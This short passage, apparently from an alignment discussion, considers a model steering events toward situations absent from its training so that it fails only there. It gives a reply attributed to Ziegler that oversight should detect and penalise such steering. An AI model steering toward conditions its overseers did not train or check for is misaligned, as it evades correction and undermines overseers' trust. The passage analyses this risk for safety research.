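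A model might also steer events towards a situation that was absent from its training and fail only there. Ziegler replies that the steering is itself unacceptable, and that oversight should detect and stop it. Training can then penalise the steering before the later failure occurs, provided that the overseers can recognise it.
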